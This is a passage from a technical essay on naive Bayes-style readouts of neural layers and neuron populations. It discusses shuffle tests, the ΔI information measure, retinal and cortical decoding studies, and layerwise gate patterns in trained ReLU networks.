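In the last row, the pair that helped most was the least dependent pair in the data. Stephens and colleagues propose calculating the difference between the two classes' errors, e(shoe) − e(bag) in the previous section, for a small group of units. This difference is more relevant to the choice of class than dependence is. If it is near zero, grouping those units would change little.

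Testing every pair takes a lot of computing, since 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs. Splitting each unit's values into 10 intervals gives 100 cells per pair and class, and each cell needs enough images. Asafu-Adjei and Betensky include all pairs, so their training time grows with the square of the number of variables. On data with only normal variables, their classifier was more accurate than one that used the full joint distribution, which again suggests that estimating fewer quantities can improve accuracy. Webb, Boughton and Wang note that two other accurate corrections also need a lot of computing, one during training and the other for each new classification.

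The last repair keeps each unit's fitted curve but learns how much it should count:

log-odds = b + a₁f₁(z₁) + … + a_N f_N(z_N)

Here fᵢ is the unit's log-likelihood ratio, and logistic regression fits the weights aᵢ together. The naive readout sets every aᵢ to 1. In the two-unit example with a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 2.11 and −4.63, so the second unit's evidence for "shoe" counts against "shoe". These weights restore the full 74% accuracy. Reweighting can't make use of a unit whose curve is flat, like unit B in the first LDA example.

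Learning the weights means fitting only N + 1 numbers for two classes, but the researcher should fit them on images that were not used to estimate the densities, because the ratios separate the classes better on those images than on new ones. The larger drawback is that the weights are harder to interpret, because each one now depends on the other units, as in a linear probe. The readout is still built from per-unit curves, but it combines them jointly, so its accuracy no longer measures what the units provide when treated as independent.

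## Measuring what is lost when dependence is ignored

The worked examples so far gave the true distribution of every layer, so the loss from assuming independence could be calculated exactly. For a trained network or a recorded brain, a researcher has only samples and must measure the loss from them. The easiest test compares the naive readout with the best single unit. A joint readout takes more work, and the shuffle test, which removes the dependence from the data, takes the most. Researchers have used these tests mostly on recordings of brain cells.

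### The best single unit

The fitted densities already give a prediction from each unit alone. If the naive readout of the whole layer scores lower on held-out images than the best single unit, adding the other units' evidence has made the predictions worse. A readout with the right weights could not do worse than its best unit, because it could give the others zero weight.

The researcher has to pick the best unit on one set of images and score it on another. Suppose 100 units each classify 60% of images correctly in a two-class task, and the researcher tests them on 200 images. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so if the units' errors are unrelated, the highest of the 100 will be about 69% by luck alone.

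Passing this test proves little, because a readout can be right more often than a single unit and still give probabilities that are far too extreme. This happens in the earlier layer of 100 correlated units, where the naive readout is right for 68% of images and a single unit for 56%. A single unit is especially easy to beat when the units are gates and there are ten equally common classes. A gate can pick out at most two of the classes, so it is right for at most 20% of images. Testing two classes at a time makes the comparison more demanding.

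### A joint readout on the same images

The next test fits a joint readout, such as LDA, logistic regression or a small neural network, to the same training images and compares it with the independent readout on the same held-out images. The gap in accuracy reflects wrong choices, while the gap in log-loss also reflects unjustified confidence.

Testing both readouts on the same images makes the comparison much more precise. On the 10,000 test images of Fashion-MNIST, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 0.36 points. Suppose only the joint readout is right on 200 images, and only the naive readout is right on another 100. The joint readout is then ahead by one point, and the standard error of that difference is 0.17 points.

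A gap can have causes other than dependence. For example, a kernel readout and a linear probe also differ in the shapes they can fit to each unit. Comparing LDA with its full covariance matrix to LDA with the off-diagonal entries set to zero avoids this problem, because the two differ only in how they treat dependence. Units can also be dependent without producing a gap, because a linear readout can't use a pair of gates whose agreement defines the class, and a joint readout with too little data may overfit.

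### The shuffle test

To shuffle a layer's data, the researcher takes all the images of one class and randomly permutes each unit's values among them, using a separate permutation for each unit. The researcher then repeats this for every other class. Each unit keeps the same values within each class, so the naive readout's curves and percentages stay the same. Shuffling removes only the relations between units within a class. In the earlier example, every real shoe turns on exactly one of two gates, but after shuffling, about a quarter of the shoes have both gates on and another quarter have both off.

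The researcher should shuffle the training and test images separately, so that no value crosses from one set to the other. The result varies from one random permutation to the next, so averaging over several is worthwhile. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* averaged over 50.

Shuffled data also help to separate the two main sources of error in a naive readout. Shuffling makes the independence assumption true, so if the readout's probabilities are still badly calibrated on shuffled test images, the cause is the fitted densities. If the probabilities are calibrated on shuffled images but not on real ones, the cause is dependence between units.

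### Two questions with different answers

Researchers use shuffling to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether dependence changes how much information the layer holds about the class. To answer it, they fit and test one joint readout on real data and another on shuffled data. The second is whether a readout has to account for the dependence. To answer that, they compare a naive readout with a joint one, testing both on real data. *Functional Clustering Drives Encoding Improvement in a Developing Brain Network*, a study of a visual area called the tectum, calls the first a question about encoding and the second a question about decoding.

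The table shows how much the answers can differ for the layers from earlier sections. It gives the accuracy of the best possible joint readout on real and on shuffled data, and of the naive readout on real data.

| Layer | Joint, real | Joint, shuffled | Naive, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shoe turns on exactly one of two gates | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Two gates that always match | 75% | 87.5% | 75% |
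| Two gates whose agreement defines the class | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 equally informative units, correlation 0.1 | 68% | 93% | 68% |
| Two unequal Gaussian units, correlation 0.55 | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| Two unequal Gaussian units, correlation 0.8 | 74% | 70% | 67% |

In the first, second and fourth rows, shuffling changes the accuracy considerably, but the naive readout still makes the best possible choices on real data. In the fifth row, shuffling does not change the accuracy, yet the naive readout loses accuracy on real data. A researcher who compared only real and shuffled data would wrongly conclude that the dependence in the fifth row's layer could safely be ignored.

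### Counting wasted questions

Accuracy doesn't register errors in the probabilities unless they change a choice. Nirenberg and Latham proposed a measure that does, called ΔI, which Latham and Roudi define as

ΔI = Σ p(z) Σ p(y | z) log₂ [p(y | z) / p_naive(y | z)]

The outer sum runs over all patterns z of the layer's values, and the inner sum runs over the classes y. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the naive one, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. ΔI averages this divergence over the patterns that occur, so it is zero only if the naive readout gives the right probabilities for all of them. ΔI also equals the naive readout's log-loss minus H(Y | Z), the lowest log-loss any readout of the layer can achieve.

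Latham and Roudi interpret ΔI as a number of yes/no questions. The best way to guess the class is to ask questions that split the remaining probability in half. Seeing the layer's values reduces the average number of questions needed by one for each bit of information they carry about the class. Using probabilities that ignore the dependence between units adds ΔI questions on average. In their example, a person thinks of a number between 1 and 1,024 but always chooses one below 513. A guesser who doesn't know this needs one extra question.

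The pair of gates of which each shoe turns on exactly one gives a simple calculation. The naive probabilities are wrong only when both gates are off, as they are for half of all images. The readout then gives "not a shoe" 80% instead of 100%, so

ΔI = 0.5 × log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.16 bits

The pair holds 1 bit of information about the class, so ΔI is 16% of the total. Even so, the naive readout classifies every image correctly.

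### The dispute over ΔI

Schneidman and colleagues objected that ΔI does not measure a loss of information. They constructed a pair of model neurons for which ΔI was larger than all the information the neurons carried, which is impossible for a loss. ΔI is also too large for the 100 gates that all repeat the same evidence. They carry 0.92 bits about the class, but ΔI is 6.5 bits because the naive readout assigns such high probability to the wrong class when it errs. In Schneidman and colleagues' view, ΔI measures the inefficiency of a code designed for the wrong probabilities.

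They also argued that ΔI can miss important correlations. One of their examples has three classes and two neurons, each with three possible responses. The first class produces the responses (1, 2) or (2, 1), the second (2, 3) or (3, 2), and the third (1, 3) or (3, 1). The pair has a synergy of 0.42 bits, which requires within-class dependence, but ΔI is zero. This objection seems weaker, because they fault ΔI for not measuring the role of correlations in encoding. The naive readout would be unsure about patterns such as (2, 2), but these never occur. It identifies the class perfectly from every pattern that does occur, so zero is the right value for someone choosing a readout.

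According to Latham and Roudi, Latham and Nirenberg later proved that ΔI is an upper bound on the information lost. If ΔI is 10% of the information, a naive readout loses at most 10%. A large ΔI is much harder to interpret, because the real loss could be anywhere between zero and that value.

Oizumi, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *A general framework for investigating how far the decoding process in the brain...*, replaced the bound with a quantity that Merhav and others had derived for receivers that decode a signal with the wrong probabilities. It amounts to the repair from the previous section that raises the naive likelihoods to whatever power gives the lowest log-loss. With β for this power, the information recovered is

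I* = H(Y) − lowest log-loss over all β

With β fixed at 1, this would equal the true information minus ΔI. Letting β vary removes the loss due only to uniform overconfidence or underconfidence.

| Layer | Information | ΔI | Loss with the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shoe turns on exactly one of two gates | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 0, as β grows without limit |
| Two gates that always match | 0.31 bits | 0.05 bits | 0, at β = 0.5 |
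| 100 gates, one pattern per class | 0.92 bits | 6.5 bits | 0, at β = 0.01 |
| Two gates whose agreement defines the class | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit, at any β |

Oizumi and colleagues show that the difference between the two measures grows with the number of units. They consider Gaussian units that are equally sensitive to a small change in the stimulus and have the same correlation c between every pair. In this case the naive weights are the best ones, and I* equals the full information. But the true information minus ΔI becomes negative once there are more than 1 + 1/c units. For a correlation of 0.01, this threshold is 101 units, which is fewer than many network layers have.

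Eyherabide (2016), in *Disambiguating the Role of Noise Correlations When Decoding Neural Populations Together*, found problems with the refined measure too. Suppose shoes make up 60% of images and bags 40%, and two units each take the values 1, 2 or 3. Shoes produce (1, 1) or (2, 2), and bags (2, 3) or (3, 2), with equal probability within each class. The naive product for (2, 2) is 1/4 for both classes, so the readout relies on the prior and gives "shoe" a probability of 60%. It therefore chooses correctly, as it does for every other pattern. The refined measure still gives a loss of 0.22 bits, or 23% of the information, because no power β can break a tie between equal likelihoods.

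The refined measure is also not additive across independent groups of units. Suppose the 100 repeating gates indicate whether an image shows a shoe or a bag, and one further gate, with the same 1% error rate, indicates an independent feature, whether the object is dark or light. Neither group loses information when read separately, because the first can use a β of 0.01 and the second a β of 1. A readout of both features together must use one β for all 101 gates. The best value is about 0.01, which gives the last gate almost no weight, and the measured loss is 0.89 of 1.84 bits. The naive readout still picks the same combination of features as the best readout would. In Eyherabide's own example with independent populations, the apparent loss can approach 100% of the information.

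Eyherabide also considers the information between the true class and the class that the naive readout chooses. This measure ignores the probabilities the readout assigns to the classes. It also can't detect consistent swaps: a readout that labelled every shoe a bag and every bag a shoe, but made no other errors, would get a perfect score.

No single number is therefore enough to measure how much a naive readout loses, and Latham and Roudi advise matching the measure to the readout. For a linear classifier, they recommend comparing its accuracy when fitted with and without the dependence. In their example of eight stimuli in two groups, ΔI is zero and the best linear classifier makes no errors, but a linear classifier fitted under the independence assumption is right only about 75% of the time for one group. For the readouts discussed here, the difference in accuracy measures how much worse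 the class choices are, and the difference in log-loss measures how much worse the probabilities are. Reporting log-loss before and after fitting β shows how much of the loss is due to overconfidence.

### Retinal recordings

Early measurements mostly suggested that ignoring correlations loses little information. In 2001, Nirenberg and colleagues recorded from pairs of ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, in mice. According to Oizumi and colleagues, no pair lost more than 11% of its information when the readout ignored correlations. Latham and Roudi list studies of several brain areas in which this loss, ΔI, was also about 10% of the information. The cat's visual thalamus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, was an exception, where some pairs lost 40%.

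Pairs of cells are a weak test of what is lost by ignoring dependence, because a small effect in each pair can add up over many cells. Oizumi and colleagues therefore recorded seven ganglion cells at once from a salamander retina. They showed a 200-second film of natural scenes 45 times and noted which cells fired in each 5-millisecond interval. They cut the film into clips, which served as the classes the readout had to identify.

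The result depended heavily on the length of the clips. With 20 clips of ten seconds each, a naive readout recovered over 90% of the information for pairs of cells but only about 60% for all seven. With clips of 100 milliseconds, it recovered over 90% even for all seven.

They explain the difference with two simulated cells that fire independently of each other at rates that change over two seconds. If the researcher treats each second as one class, both cells have the same average rate in both classes, but in one class their rates rise and fall together. This looks like a correlation between the cells. Nothing else distinguishes the classes, so a naive readout gets no information. With half-second classes, the average rates differ and the naive readout gets nearly all of the information. Much of the apparent importance of correlations in the ten-second clips may have come from grouping different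 moments of the film under one label.

Later evidence shows that the loss can also be large with less coarse classes. Ruda and colleagues placed pieces of rat retina on an array of electrodes and recorded how the ganglion cells responded to a flickering checkerboard, in daylight-level light and in moonlight-level light 10,000 times dimmer. They grouped each cell with its recorded neighbours and fitted two models to every group. One treated the cells as independent given the stimulus, and the other let each cell's spikes affect the firing of its neighbours. They then used Bayes' rule to estimate the brightness of the square over the central cell across six frames.

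They tested two types of cell that respond to darkening, transient cells with brief responses and sustained cells with longer ones. As a baseline, they decoded each group's central cell alone. They call it "population failure" when this cell beats the naive readout of its whole group. They resampled the data 500 times for each group and counted how often this happened.

| Cell type and light level | Groups | Information gained by modelling correlations | Average frequency of population failure | Single cell's advantage when it won |
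|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, daylight | 55 | 22% | 50% | 19% |
| Transient, moonlight | 37 | 105% | 83% | 75% |
| Sustained, daylight | 37 | 2.9% | 19% | 1.9% |
| Sustained, moonlight | 20 | 4.4% | 28% | 0.7% |

These gains are relative to the naive readout, so they are not directly comparable with the 11% above, which is a share of the total. A gain of 22% means the naive readout missed about 18% of what the joint one recovered, and a gain of 105% means it missed about half.

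The strength of the correlations between cells is a better explanation for the population failure here than poor fits to individual cells. Poor fits can't explain it, because the single-cell readout used the same fitted parameters for each cell as the naive readout. The correlation between neighbouring transient cells more than doubled from daylight to moonlight, while the correlation between sustained cells was much lower at both light levels. When a group of transient cells fires together, a naive readout treats each cell as independent evidence and estimates a large drop in brightness, but a smaller drop is more likely if the cells are strongly correlated.

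Ruda and colleagues also decoded a spatial pattern of squares from a single frame. Under moonlight, 18 cells treated as independent gave less information than 7 cells with their correlations modelled. The exact figures depend on the models, which explained only about 60% of the variance in firing rates. A more accurate joint model might show a different loss of information.

Other studies of larger groups have had mixed results. Latham and Roudi cite work by Pillow and colleagues on 27 macaque ganglion cells, where ignoring correlations lowered the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio by about 20%. They consider this loss small because it could have grown in proportion to the number of cells. They also cite Ganmor and colleagues, who recorded about 100 retinal cells and could identify new stimuli about three times faster with a model that included correlations.

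### Cortical recordings

*Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* answered both questions with measurements from the part of the rat brain that processes touch from the whiskers. The experimenters vibrated the whiskers at 12 strengths, 100 times each, and measured how well a linear readout could tell the strengths apart. Removing the correlations had no systematic effect once the weights were optimized. The changes ranged from −9.6% to 12.5% and averaged 0.9%. But a readout that ignored the correlations in the real data performed up to 30% worse than one that used them, and the loss grew with the number of neurons. The two Gaussian units with a correlation of 0.55 showed the same combination of effects.

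Vibrating the whiskers before the test changed the two effects in opposite directions. In groups of eight neurons, correlations reduced the performance of the best linear readout by 3.8% without prior vibration and by 14.6% after strong vibration. But the loss from ignoring the correlations became smaller. The study attributes the decrease to the neurons' average responses becoming more alike, which brought the best weights closer to equal.

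In *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions*, Chaplin, Hagan and colleagues (2018) found much smaller effects in the visual cortex of marmosets. They recorded 17 groups of 4 to 27 units while dots drifted left or right, with varying shares of the dots moving in the same direction. They trained one LDA readout on real data and another, which they call "correlation blind", on shuffled data. For each readout, they found the threshold, the share of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82% of the time.

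Removing the correlations from both training and test data lowered the threshold by a median of 2.7%. Ignoring them, by testing the blind readout on real data, raised it by a median of 1.6%. This increase was consistent across groups but not significant in any single group. The groups that gained most from removing correlations lost little or nothing from ignoring them. The joint readout always beat the best single unit. Chaplin and colleagues did not report that comparison for the blind readout, so we can't tell from their study how often population failure occurs in this area.

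Group size seems to matter in the cortex as well. Latham and Roudi cite a study by Ince and colleagues in which ΔI was small for pairs and triplets of whisker neurons but about 40% of the information for groups of eight. Since ΔI is an upper bound, the true loss may have been lower. In the one case Latham and Roudi know of where researchers measured both ΔI and the true loss, they were very close.

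More recent work has often focused on the encoding question. *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes*, a study of the auditory pathway, found that pairs of neurons gave better predictions than single neurons. In the auditory thalamus and cortex, performance soon stopped improving as the groups grew, which the study attributes to noise correlations between neurons tuned to similar sounds. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* calculated redundancy and synergy for every pair of neurons in each recording session of mice moving through a maze. Neither redundancy nor synergy determines how much a naive readout loses, as the earlier examples showed.

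None of these tests is possible when the researcher pools cells from separate sessions, as *The Spatiotemporal Organization of Motor Cortex Activity Supporting Manual Dexterity* (2025) did when it decoded up to 100 units with a naive readout. Cells from different sessions never responded to the same event, so pooling them has the same effect as shuffling. A naive readout can look excellent on such data because the independence assumption is true for them. If the 100 correlated units in the table had come from 100 separate sessions, the readout would have scored 93%, even though it is right only 68% of the time on the units' simultaneous values.

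### Which tests carry over to artificial networks

A researcher can read every unit of an artificial network for the same image, so pooling is never necessary. Samples are also far more plentiful than in recordings of brain cells. All three tests therefore work on artificial networks, and they give more precise results than they do for brains. The researcher should still score every readout on images that the network wasn't trained on, because the relations between units may also differ between familiar and new images.

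ΔI is only partly applicable to a network layer, because computing it exactly requires the true posterior, which cannot be determined for 100 units even with thousands of images per class. The researcher can instead subtract the held-out log-loss of the best available joint readout from that of the naive readout. No readout can have an average log-loss below H(Y | Z), so this difference tends to understate ΔI. The naive probabilities are certainly poor if the difference is large, but it may be small because the joint readout missed the same information.

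Networks also allow a test that would be very hard to do in a brain. Researchers can shuffle each unit's outputs separately among images of the same class, feed the shuffled values into the next layer, and measure the network's accuracy. A drop in accuracy shows that the later layers are sensitive to how the units vary together. It doesn't necessarily show that they extract information from the dependence, because shuffling creates patterns that no image produces, and the network may handle these badly for other reasons.

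The salamander result applies especially to networks, because a network has no internal noise and all of its within-class dependence comes from grouping different images under one label. Fashion-MNIST, for example, has separate labels for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Suppose a researcher merges them into one class of shoes, and two gates are both on for nearly all ankle boots and both off for nearly all sandals. The gates are then strongly dependent among shoes, even if they are independent within each type. To check, the researcher can fit the naive readout to the three original labels and add their probabilities. If this closes most of the gap to the joint readout, the dependence came mainly from mixing the types.

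## What the readout shows from layer to layer

The readouts that Davel and colleagues ran on artificial networks in 2020 show how the accuracy of a naive readout changes with depth, during training, and between narrow and wide networks. The study used neither a shuffle test nor a fitted joint readout, so it doesn't show how much the independence assumption lowered accuracy. Later studies, several by the same group at North-West University in South Africa, help to interpret the 2020 results.

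### The networks and their gates

All the networks were fully connected, and nearly all had ReLU units. They classified handwritten digits from MNIST or clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. One series had up to 10 hidden layers of 100 units each, and another had 10 hidden layers of 20 to 200 units each. The main example, a Fashion-MNIST network with 6 hidden layers of 100 units, has about 130,000 weights, which was small even in 2020. Davel and colleagues trained the ReLU networks to minimize squared error, left out common refinements such as dropout and batch normalization, and ran each experiment from three random starting points.

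One experiment measured the share of each digit's images that turned on each unit in an MNIST network with 10 hidden layers. In the first two hidden layers, most units were on for some images of several digits. Deeper in the network, a unit was on for either almost all of a digit's images or none of them. This change happened within a few layers, not gradually over all ten.

The rule that updates the weights helps to explain how units can specialize. For the weight that leads from unit k to unit j in the next layer, one image contributes a change proportional to

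(output of k) × Σ (product of the weights along a path) × (target − output at the end of the path)

The sum runs over all active paths, which are paths from j to the output layer whose units are all on for this image. If k or j is off, the image has no effect on the weight. A unit's incoming weights therefore change only in response to images that turn it on. This accounts for units that respond to particular groups of images, but it doesn't predict that the groups will be whole classes, or which layer that will happen in.

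### From one pattern per image to one pattern per class

Davel and colleagues measured the change using the perplexity of a layer's on/off patterns within a class, which is e raised to the entropy of those patterns. This gives an effective number of patterns, which is N if each of the class's N images has its own pattern, 2 if the images are split evenly between two patterns, and 1 if they all share one.

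In networks with enough layers and units, perplexity on the test images (about 1,000 per class) was close to 1,000 in the first two hidden layers and close to 1 in the later ones. The drop was sharper in wider networks and more gradual on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. Once a network was deep enough, extra layers only added more low-perplexity layers at the end. Very narrow networks had lower perplexity in their early layers too. Even 20 gates can form over a million patterns, so a shortage of patterns doesn't explain this.

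Perplexity describes one class at a time, so it would also be 1 if all images of all classes produced the same pattern. The gates would then hold no information about the class, but the high accuracy of the gate readout rules this out for the later layers. The perplexity also can't be exactly 1 in every class, because the readout would then make almost no errors, and it made about as many as the network. If 90% of a class's images share one pattern and the other 10% share another, the perplexity is 1.38, which looks the same as 1 on a plot that runs up to 1,000.

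Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, repeated the count with 55,000 training images and fitted a decision tree to each layer's gates. A decision tree checks one gate, then uses the answer to choose which gate to check next, until it reaches a class. It is a joint readout, because the meaning of one gate can depend on the state of another. The table gives averages over three MNIST networks with 10 hidden layers of 100 units:

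| Hidden layer | Distinct patterns | Splits in the tree | Test accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 7 | 161 | 9 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

Even the last layer has about 20 patterns per class, but a few of them cover most of the images. When Mouton and Davel kept only patterns shared by at least 1,000 images, 15 patterns remained in layer 10, and a tree fitted to those 15 still classified 95.75% of test images correctly.

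In these wide MNIST networks, no two training images from different classes shared a pattern in any layer. For the first layer, this is weak evidence that the gates separate the classes, because almost no images shared a pattern, even within the same class. The tree's accuracy on new images is better evidence.

In narrower networks, images from different classes shared patterns. In the fifth layer of a Fashion-MNIST network with 40 units per layer, one image of an unusual shirt had the same pattern as 2,189 images of trousers, so no readout of that layer's gates could label both correctly. The network still classified all its training images correctly, so the sizes of the units' outputs must have distinguished the shirt from the trousers.

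### Accuracy by layer

Davel and colleagues plotted the accuracies of their three naive readouts without giving a table of numbers, so the safest findings are the order of the readouts and the direction of the changes. In the first layer of the main Fashion-MNIST network, the combined readout was more accurate than the gate and pre-activation readouts. The differences shrank with depth, and all three had almost identical accuracy in the later hidden layers. By the end of training, the readouts in those layers matched the network's accuracy or slightly exceeded it.

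The gates explain the agreement in late layers. When a unit is on for nearly all images of some classes and nearly none of the others, the sign of its pre-activation carries almost all of the unit's information about the class. All three readouts will misclassify a test image that produces the wrong class's pattern, and the network's output layer probably will too. A readout can still be slightly more accurate than the network, because the output layer is only one possible classifier of the last hidden layer, and not necessarily the best. A small lead on 10,000 test images could also be due to chance.

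During training, accuracy improved much more in the later layers than in the early ones. Much of the gain came within the first epoch (one pass through the training images). At the very start, the pre-activation readout did poorly compared with the gate readout. Davel and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that the spread of the pre-activations was changing quickly, which made the kernel bandwidth a poor fit.

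In networks with too few layers, the three readouts never converged. In networks with too few units per layer, the early layers did much worse, especially when the readout used their gates. Wider networks had more accurate readouts in the later layers, whichever estimate the readout used. On MNIST, accuracies were higher and the three readouts converged in an earlier layer.

Davel and colleagues also trained a Fashion-MNIST network with 7 hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units, this time with cross-entropy loss. The gate readout again worked well, even though a sigmoid has no sharp threshold. In the deeper layers, the pre-activation readout was slightly more accurate than the gate readout, as one would expect because it contains more information.

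### Why the combined readout wins in the first layer

The opposite problem appears in the first layer of the ReLU networks, where the combined readout was more accurate than the pre-activation readout. The combined readout discards the size of every negative pre-activation, so it can't have more information. If the fitted curves were exact and the units were independent given the class, the pre-activation readout would make the best possible use of its data and be at least as accurate. At least one of these conditions must have failed. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Davel and colleagues describe this network as typical of all those they analysed.

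Both readouts use the same number for every unit that is on. They differ only for units that are off, where the combined readout uses a count and the pre-activation readout uses a fitted curve.

A bad fit could explain the result. In an earlier example, a single training image caused a value beyond the training data to favour one class by a factor of 146. The combined readout avoids this error if the value is far below zero, because the unit is then off.

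Dependence between units could also explain why the pre-activation readout is less accurate than the combined readout, even with perfect curves. Suppose shoes and bags are equally common, and unit A is on for 80% of shoes and 20% of bags. Ten other units always share the same pre-activation, either −1 or −2. It is −1 for 60% of shoes and 40% of bags, independently of unit A. These ten units are always off, so the combined readout relies on unit A and is right for 80% of images. In the pre-activation readout, their ten factors of 1.5 multiply to about 58, which outweighs unit A's factor of 4, so the readout always follows the ten units and is right for only 60% of images.

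Another sign that dependence between units played a part is that the pre-activation readout of the first layers seemed to get worse as the networks got wider, which Davel and colleagues call curious. If each added unit brought new evidence and its own unrelated fitting error, the total evidence would grow in proportion to the number of units and the typical total error only with the square root of that number, so wider layers should do better. A decline suggests that the units repeat evidence, or that an unusual image falls in the badly fitted tails of many units at once. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each width is a separately trained network, and the units in wider networks may be less informative.

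Davel and colleagues report no test that separates the two causes, but three fairly simple ones would:

| Test on the first layer | If the curves are at fault | If dependence is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the test images' values within each class | The combined readout stays ahead | The pre-activation readout catches up or overtakes it |
| Compare each unit's held-out log-loss under the two estimates | The pre-activation estimate is worse for many units | The pre-activation estimate is as good or better |
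| Replace the curve below zero with counts in two or three intervals | The disadvantage disappears | The disadvantage remains |

The third test works because it uses counts, which don't require choosing a bandwidth. With 6,000 images per class, the standard error of a share is at most 0.65 percentage points. If both causes contribute, shuffling will narrow the gap but not close it.

Rescaling units provides a further check on the readout. Davel (2020) observes in *Using Summary Layers to Probe Neural Network Behaviour* that dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive constant, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's answers unchanged. A kernel readout with one fixed bandwidth would still change, because the unit's values are now on a different scale. If this rescaling changes the readout's accuracy, the fitted curves depend on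 a detail that doesn't affect the network's answers.

### What a rising curve means

No layer can hold more information about the class than the one before it, so the rise in accuracy across layers can't come from new information. The later layers are also a readout of the first layer, and their accuracy is that of the whole network. When the combined readout of the first layer is less accurate than the network, the gap comes from information that the layer's outputs contain but the naive readout can't extract.

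A researcher can read more of this information unit by unit in deeper layers. Each unit may separate the classes better on its own, or dependence between units may reduce accuracy less, but the accuracy curve alone doesn't show which. Mouton and Davel's decision trees, which read the units jointly, show the same change. The tree for the first layer needs 4,682 splits to reach 89.60% accuracy, while the tree for the seventh needs only nine to reach 97.85%.

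In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) found similar curves with linear probes. They compare the early layers to a photograph of a lion printed as a list of byte values. The list contains the whole picture, but a person couldn't read it fast enough to recognize the lion and escape.

Their largest example is ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. The probe's error on new images was 99% at the input, 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last, and it fell at nearly every block. Part of this decline may come from the way they limited the number of weights in each probe, which was to average each channel of a layer over all positions in the image. This leaves the probe 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. At the input, it would leave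 only the photograph's average red, green and blue, so the 99% error is weak evidence about what the pixels contain.

Accuracy can rise from layer to layer even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after each operation in a small convolutional network for MNIST while its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. A researcher should therefore compare a naive readout's curve with the same curve for the untrained network to find out how much of the rise is due to training.

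Linear probes fit their weights jointly, so the independence assumption can't explain why their accuracy rises from layer to layer. This makes it more plausible that the rise in the naive readouts reflects a real change in the layers. But Davel and colleagues don't report linear probes of their own networks, so it is unclear how much of the first layer's shortfall a linear probe would have recovered.

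### Low accuracy with the information present

Davel's summary layers are an extreme example of layers holding information that a naive readout can miss. A summary layer is a hidden layer with only two units, placed just before the output layer. Davel trained MNIST networks with one ordinary hidden layer followed by a summary layer. With 300 units in the ordinary layer, the network classified 95.0% of test images correctly, so the outputs of the two summary units are enough to tell ten digits apart quite well.

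The two gates have only four possible patterns, so a gate readout could name at most four digits. On the MNIST test set, that limits its accuracy to about 42%. Reading the values instead of the gates may not help enough, because the class depends on how the two values compare. If a and b are the units' outputs, the output layer prefers digit c to digit d when

a (w_cA − w_dA) + b (w_cB − w_dB) > 0

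where w_cA is the weight from unit A to the output for digit c, and so on. When b is above zero, this amounts to checking whether a / b is above or below a fixed cutoff. Each digit thus has its own range of ratios, and the most common confusions, such as 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, were between digits with neighbouring ranges.

Images with the same ratio between two units' values can have small or large values in both. The two values then rise and fall together within a class, and a naive readout ignores this dependence. Each unit's values, taken separately, may overlap heavily between digits that the ratio separates well.

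### High accuracy without evidence of use

Mouton and Davel's later trees have nine splits, the minimum for ten classes, because each split adds one branch. Such a tree checks at most nine of the layer's 100 gates, yet it is nearly as accurate as the network, so this readout does not need the other gates. A naive readout multiplies the evidence from all 100, so its probabilities are probably far too extreme.

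The network may not depend on the gates that the tree selects. A unit can reveal the class perfectly and still have almost no influence on the output, for example because its outgoing weights are close to zero. To learn whether the network uses a unit, a researcher has to change its value and see whether the output changes.

### Mixed classes

Units can also divide a class into parts. Theunissen, Davel and Barnard (2020), in *Benign interpolation of noise in deep learning*, trained networks with 10 hidden layers of 512 units on partly corrupted data. In one version, they replaced some images with random noise but kept the labels. The networks fitted all the training data, and their accuracy on clean test images barely fell until few clean training images were left. Random labels raised the test error more, roughly in line with the share of wrong labels.

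Theunissen and colleagues found that a unit tended to respond mainly to the clean images of a class or mainly to the corrupted ones. Their measure of this, called polarisation, is

polarisation = 2 × |½ − s|

where s is the corrupted share of the class's images that turn the unit on. A value of 1 means that the unit responds to only one kind. However, the measure is easy to interpret only when about half the images are corrupted. If 10% are, a unit that treats both kinds alike already scores 0.8.

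This kind of specialization creates dependence within a class, as merging sandals and ankle boots did in the earlier example. Fitting the clean and corrupted images separately would remove the dependence that comes from mixing them.

Theunissen and colleagues measured how closely the images that activate a unit align with its weights. High alignment appeared in deeper layers when the training labels were wrong, but in earlier layers when the images were noise. The layer at which units become selective therefore depends on the training data as well as on the network's size.

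### On/off patterns in larger networks

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) recorded the gates of entire networks instead of single layers. Nearly every training image had its own pattern of gates, but images from the same class had similar patterns. On five convolutional networks trained on MNIST, they labelled each new image by the training images with the most similar patterns, with 98.6% to 99.5% accuracy. Images in a class can therefore have many different patterns and still be easy to classify. Since the recorded gates include those of the late layers, these scores don't show what the early layers contain.

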